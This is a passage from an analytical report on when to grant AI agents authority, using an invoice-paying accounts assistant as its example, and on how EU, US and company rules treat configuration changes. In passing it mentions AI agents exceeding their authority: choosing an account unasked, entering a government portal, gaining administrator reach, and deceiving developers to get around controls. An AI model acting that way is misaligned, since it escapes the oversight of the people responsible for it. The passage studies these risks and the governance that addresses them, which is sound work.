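The company's leaders have since suggested a shared rule of this kind for increases in capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each set threshold. The thresholds could rise as trust in the safeguards grows. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the thresholds.

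### The cost of withholding authority

An operator can also wait too long. Suppose letting the assistant submit payments saves the firm $5 an invoice, and the upper bound on the expected loss is $3 an invoice. Even at that bound, the firm would gain an average of $2 an invoice, which it would forgo if it required another year of error-free drafts first.

The assistant's failure rate should be compared with that of the alternative, which is rarely perfect. If the clerk wrongly pays one invoice in 200, her failure rate is 0.5%, so an assistant with an upper bound of 0.3% on the same error would be safer. But the clerk's mistakes are mostly unrelated to each other, whereas a trick that fools the assistant once may fool it every time.

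In other settings, caution can lead to deaths. Suppose a hospital agent notices a dangerous drug dose at night but may only write to a log that a nurse reads in the morning. If the hospital lets it page the doctor on call, a false alarm means the doctor loses a few minutes of sleep, so the hospital needs very little evidence before allowing it.

Feng and colleagues add that a person's involvement can make results worse, for example when the information is too complex for them to follow. This is a good argument for level 5 agents, but it applies in the cases where people would also find it hardest to notice that the agent had gone wrong. Before relying on this argument, an operator should measure results with and without the person.

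Restrictions can delay even safety research, and they seem to have done so at OpenAI. When the company moved its paused work to more secure systems in August, it moved safety and alignment research first.

Anthropic's constitution openly accepts that a model which never acts outside human control will also hold back when acting alone would have done good. Anthropic hopes that such occasions are rare but admits that they might not be. It accepts this loss because nobody can yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough to tell the good cases from the bad ones. That argument is strong for irrevocable power, where one mistake could be permanent, but much weaker for a $200 payment that the firm can afford to lose. Applying the same caution to the payment would mostly waste the clerk's time.

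### Evidence-dependent authority for the accounts assistant

Shajari's scheme would fit the wholesale firm fairly well. The finance manager sets a ceiling: the assistant may submit payments of up to $200 each, within the existing $2,000 daily cap, to bank accounts already in the supplier register. The assistant starts below the ceiling, with drafts only, and moves up once the firm has this evidence:

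| Evidence | What it supports | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| On 200 invoices, the assistant recorded whether it would pay and the clerk decided separately; it made no mistakes | It judges ordinary invoices correctly | The model, harness or memory changes |
| The firm's outside accountant mixed in 60 forged invoices, and the assistant rejected them all | It rejects forgeries of these kinds | A new kind of forgery appears, or six months pass |
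| The clerk revoked the assistant's login and made the payments by hand for a day | The firm can take the permission back | The clerk leaves or changes duties |

The first test needs only 200 invoices because a wrong payment now costs at most $200. It takes five working days and bounds the failure rate at 1.5%, which keeps the expected loss to at most $3 a run. The 60 forgeries bound the failure rate on forgeries at 5%. At that rate, five real forgeries a year would cost the firm at most $50 on average. Forgers who learn that the firm pays small bills automatically will send more forged ones, so the clerk should count the forgeries that arrive.

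Suppose the vendor updates the model on a Saturday. The existing test results describe the old model, so on Monday the assistant can only draft payments. The payment software also rejects anything the assistant queued on Friday under its old authority. Once the new model has passed the first two tests, the assistant can submit payments again. If the assistant ever submits a payment without authority, the firm should immediately limit the assistant to drafting again, regardless of the bound. One failure in 200 runs would raise the bound only from 1.5% to about 2.4%, but the cause could affect every later payment.

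In the test on 200 invoices, the assistant only recorded what it would do. *DelegationBench* showed that models can be less cautious when they act, so the test is weaker evidence than it appears. The first weeks of real payments are therefore part of the test, and the clerk should check every payment the assistant makes during them.

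## What laws, standards and company policies require when a configuration changes

Under the finance manager's own rule, the accounts assistant goes back to drafting whenever its model is updated. Suppose she now keeps the same model but gives the assistant a tool that runs code and ten times as much processing for each invoice. The firm is based in the European Union, which has a general law on AI. Whether anyone must reassess the assistant depends on what each rule regulates. Some rules apply to a system's purpose, others to the model inside it, and only a few to the settings an operator controls.

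### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems mainly according to how they are used. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four tiers: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems that must disclose that they are AI, and minimal-risk systems, which include most AI. High-risk systems are safety components of products such as medical devices, or serve listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. They need a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before it is sold or used.

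Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this as a later change that the provider (the company responsible for the system) did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance. A change of intended purpose also counts. *Recital 128*, in the same edition, lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples, so a modification can be substantial even if the model stays the same.

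*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies the definition to agents, with the example of a system that gains functions for using outside tools and working more autonomously. It also proposes that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, publish a list of changes that can affect compliance. The list would include new tools and data sources, agent software, rewritten system instructions, weaker filters and different arrangements for human oversight. This list covers most of what an operator can configure but leaves out a larger compute budget.

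A provider can avoid some reassessments by including planned changes in the first assessment. If the first assessment of a recruitment agent covers access to a calendar and an email account, adding them later is not a substantial modification. CERRE calls the breadth of that first assessment a strategic choice. A broad assessment saves work later but requires the provider to predict how the added tools will behave together.

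### When an operator takes on the provider's duties

Under Article 25 of the Act, an operator, which the Act calls a deployer, becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The operator then needs its own conformity assessment. The original provider normally has to provide information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

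Paying invoices is not a listed purpose, so the accounts assistant's new tool triggers none of this, even if it runs as administrator and lets the assistant change every record in the office. But if the finance manager asks the assistant to rate sole traders who want to buy on credit, the assistant would be assessing individuals' creditworthiness, which the Act lists as high-risk. The firm would then probably become a provider, even though the assistant gained no new access.

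This focus on purpose makes sense for a law about harm to people's rights, because a credit rating can harm someone regardless of what the software can access. But it means the Act may not cover a large increase in effective control. The problem is worse for a general-purpose agent, which has no assessed purpose to compare a change with. Article 25 is written on the assumption that somebody chose the purpose, but CERRE points out that such an agent could start a high-risk activity while pursuing a broader task, without anyone having deployed it for that activity.

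The Commission's draft guidelines partly fix this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines extend the high-risk rules to linked and agentic systems that coordinate actions for a high-risk purpose.

When systems are linked, it is also hard to say which one changed. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor updates its model under a plan agreed in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the ward system may perform worse although its vendor hasn't changed it. Reviewing each system's changes separately would miss this effect, much as reviewing the accounts assistant's permissions one at a time missed the deployment service.

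### Human oversight and the later dates

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A provider that removed human approval from a high-risk system would therefore probably need a new assessment, unless the original assessment had allowed for the change.

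Keeping the approval step would not by itself satisfy the Act, because the oversight has to be effective. If a clerk approves everything, that could be a breach even though the settings look compliant. An inspector could test for this by planting errors and checking whether the clerk catches them.

None of these duties applies yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most high-risk systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption does not cover systems meant for public authorities.

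A configuration change could therefore bring an old system under the Act for the first time. An employer that has used a recruitment agent since early 2027 might have no high-risk duties until it adds video analysis in 2029. This gives the employer a reason to leave the agent unchanged, or to describe a large change as a small one.

### The Code of Practice names tools and run-time compute

The clearest configuration trigger is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues. This is the voluntary code whose safety chapter defines loss of control. A developer that signs it commits to giving the AI Office a model report, which justifies the claim that a model's large-scale risks are acceptable. The developer has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification.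 The code gives these examples, among others:

- The model gets access to additional tools.
- The model gets more compute at run time.
- The model's use, or the way it is built into AI systems, changes materially.
- A serious incident or a near miss occurs with this model or a similar one.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The developer must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances are unchanged or another exception applies.

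The code also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life. The developer chooses what triggers them, such as wider user access, more run-time compute or new affordances, and must justify its choice.

Most of this depends on the word "materially", and the developer is the first to judge what is material. If it tested its model with code execution and a larger token budget than any customer uses, its report would already cover the accounts assistant's new settings. The report would be much harder to defend if testing had stopped at 10 million tokens while customers routinely used 100 million, because AISI found gains over that range. The code therefore gives a developer a good reason to test at the largest budgets it sells.

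Oversight settings are a less certain case. The examples don't include a vendor changing a default from human approval to automated review. This might count as a material change in the model's use, but a developer could argue that only the product around the model has changed.

The code doesn't bind the wholesale firm. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adding a tool or raising the run-time budget tenfold uses no training compute. Ord identified this weakness in training-compute thresholds, and here it affects who is held responsible.

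### Who checks in Brussels

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could also demand access to the most advanced models from that date, but that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. If each reviewed one change per working day, the unit would review about 8,000 a year. That might cover updates from a few dozen developers, but not changes at every firm that uses an agent.

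The Commission seems to be starting with incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Under the code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for other serious harm. Such a report can force a review of a configuration, but only after the configuration has failed.

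### Rules about confirmation and personal data

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would regulate an oversight setting directly. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes its rules for software that concludes contracts for consumers. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a certain price), or none. She could change this setting at any time. If the agent's provider had a conflict of interest, such as a payment from the seller, she would have to confirm the contract whatever setting she had chosen.

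This would stop a vendor from changing a default to move shoppers to an agent that buys without asking. It might not have helped Matt Robb, the keyboard seller, who made the choice himself but misunderstood it. The proposal leaves out financial services and agents that businesses use, so it wouldn't apply to the accounts assistant. The rules would take effect only 12 months after the final law enters into force.

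William Fry reports that a US federal appeals court recently lifted an order that Amazon had won against the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI company. The court held that, on the facts before it, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the US law on computer fraud. This suggests that users are responsible for access they direct, but not necessarily for access they never asked for, as in the wallet case, where the model chose the account by itself.

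Data protection law may be the only binding law whose requirements change much with the wholesale firm's configuration. Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must assess processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and review the assessment when the risk changes. The firm probably doesn't need an assessment for an assistant that reads supplier invoices, but it might need one if running code as administrator lets the assistant work through payroll records. The firm would do the review itself, and the regulator would probably see it only after a complaint or a leak.

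Britain has similar rules, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is working out how to apply them to agents. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities*, Malcolm (2026) writes for the office that agents' changing data permissions may pose security risks. The office expects organisations to be able to show continuing compliance, and it plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

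### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a new report.

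A developer could therefore use the European triggers in California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how one document could serve both regimes, and includes a section on updating model reports. But a developer could instead count only changes to the model itself, and then new tools would never require a new report.

SB 53 covers internal use better, which matters because many of the 2026 incidents involved models that developers were testing or using themselves. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. A research agent that gained internet access could appear in such a summary even if the public never used it.

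Incident reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Stix and colleagues note that reportable incidents include loss of control, but the law counts it only when it causes death or bodily injury. A model that spends someone else's test currency or enters a government portal would not qualify under that category. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

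New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and also applies to developers of the most advanced models, but it requires them to report an incident within 72 hours. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 among enacted and proposed frameworks that mention loss of control. A framework can mention loss of control without requiring a new assessment when an agent's access grows.

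The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate, defines loss of control much more broadly. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the definition includes a system that changes its safety constraints without authorisation or operates beyond the scope people intended. Read literally, this would cover an accounts assistant that deletes the line about asking the clerk. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such events are, and under a definition this broad they would be very common.

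### Standards, company frameworks and the White House accord

Voluntary guidance comes closer to the wholesale firm's situation than most of these laws do. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software agents. In it, NIST asks how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions are hard to predict, and whether authorisation can update when an agent's context changes. These are the right questions, but NIST published the paper to seek comments, and it sets no requirements.

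Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also from early 2026, advises organisations that deploy agents to limit each agent's tools and access in advance, define the points where a person must approve the agent's actions, and keep monitoring the agent in use. A firm that followed this advice would probably have questioned the code-execution tool, but nobody would check whether the firm was following it.

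Developers' policies mostly respond to changes in capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and note that most risk management is still voluntary.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses configuration changes more directly than the policies of the other two largest developers. The April 2025 version covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as major new features, if the change means that earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. It also covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance in capability. OpenAI's staff and leaders decide whether a change meets these conditions.

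Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to call for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. New tools could contribute to those improvements but did not trigger an assessment by themselves. The February 2026 version relies on regular risk reports. Google DeepMind's framework depends mainly on whether a model reaches certain capability levels. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses, partly recognizing that deployment matters too.

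A regular report will eventually reflect a configuration change, but perhaps months after the agent got its new access. None of these policies requires a developer to assess what one customer connects to a model.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader but weaker, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could usefully examine how a company approves wider access for its own agents.

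### The accounts assistant under each instrument

The table applies the main instruments to the accounts assistant's code-execution tool and tenfold compute budget.

| Instrument | Does the change require a fresh assessment? | Who must act | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | No, because paying invoices is not a listed use | Nobody | Nobody |
| Code of Practice | Only if it materially undermines the model report | The model's developer | The AI Office |
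| EU data protection law | Perhaps, if it raises the risk to people's data | The firm | The data regulator, usually afterwards |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because the model is the same | The model's developer | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason | The model's developer | State authorities |
| Singapore's framework | It recommends controls but cannot compel them | The firm | Nobody outside the firm |
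| OpenAI's framework | Only if OpenAI changes its own deployment significantly | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders |

Most duties fall on organisations that may not know about the change, rather than on the people who do. The finance manager knows what she connected. The developer can see from its billing that she uses ten times as many tokens, but it may not know that the office server now runs whatever the model writes. CERRE says a provider with many customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor every use of its system. The AI Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

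### Whether configuration should trigger a review

The case for such rules is that a model can gain much more control through changes that wouldn't trigger a model-based rule. If a system is worth reviewing before deployment because of what it could do, a later change that adds as much control is worth reviewing too. Otherwise an operator can get a narrow system approved and widen it the following week. A duty to review would also make someone responsible for changes that might otherwise happen gradually without a deliberate decision, as when the wholesale firm came to let its assistant pay most bills.

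The main objection to reviewing every change is the time it takes. If a company ran 20 agents, changed each one's settings once a week and spent four hours reviewing each change, the reviews would take 4,160 hours a year, or more than two full-time jobs. Much of that time would go to new date formats and reworded instructions. Staff would learn to rush the forms, much as users click through permission prompts, and some would put off useful repairs to avoid the paperwork.

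A narrower rule would remove most of this burden by applying only when an agent gains the ability to run code, move money, create credentials or change permissions, or when a person stops approving its actions. If one change in 50 qualified, the same company would do about 21 reviews a year, taking 84 hours. Reviews can also reuse earlier test results. CERRE cites EU product guidance under which a company doesn't have to repeat tests of anything a modification doesn't affect.

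A company could still stay below a narrow trigger by making many small changes, deliberately or not. CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but cautions that this would add to the compliance burden. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported the research series and would benefit from its advice to keep routine updates outside the rules, which makes the suggestion of a periodic check more notable. The check also fits the problem well, because authority tends to accumulate in steps that each look minor.

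Regulators can't inspect millions of private settings files, and requiring firms to submit them would expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. A more practical law could make operators keep dated records of what each agent could reach and who approved that access, and let regulators demand the records after an incident. Tax authorities similarly require businesses to keep accounts but audit only some of them. Such records would do little to prevent a first disaster that leaves nothing to inspect, so the highest-stakes deployments would still need a check in advance.

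A rule triggered by new tools would have missed the accounts assistant's original route to administrator control, because the firm had only let it edit text files. The route could also have opened without any change to the assistant, if the firm had installed the deployment service a month later. A good rule would therefore apply to any change in what an agent can reach, including changes that come from the systems around it. Such a rule is harder to write into law than a list of tools, and a small firm would probably need software from its vendor to work out what its agent can reach.
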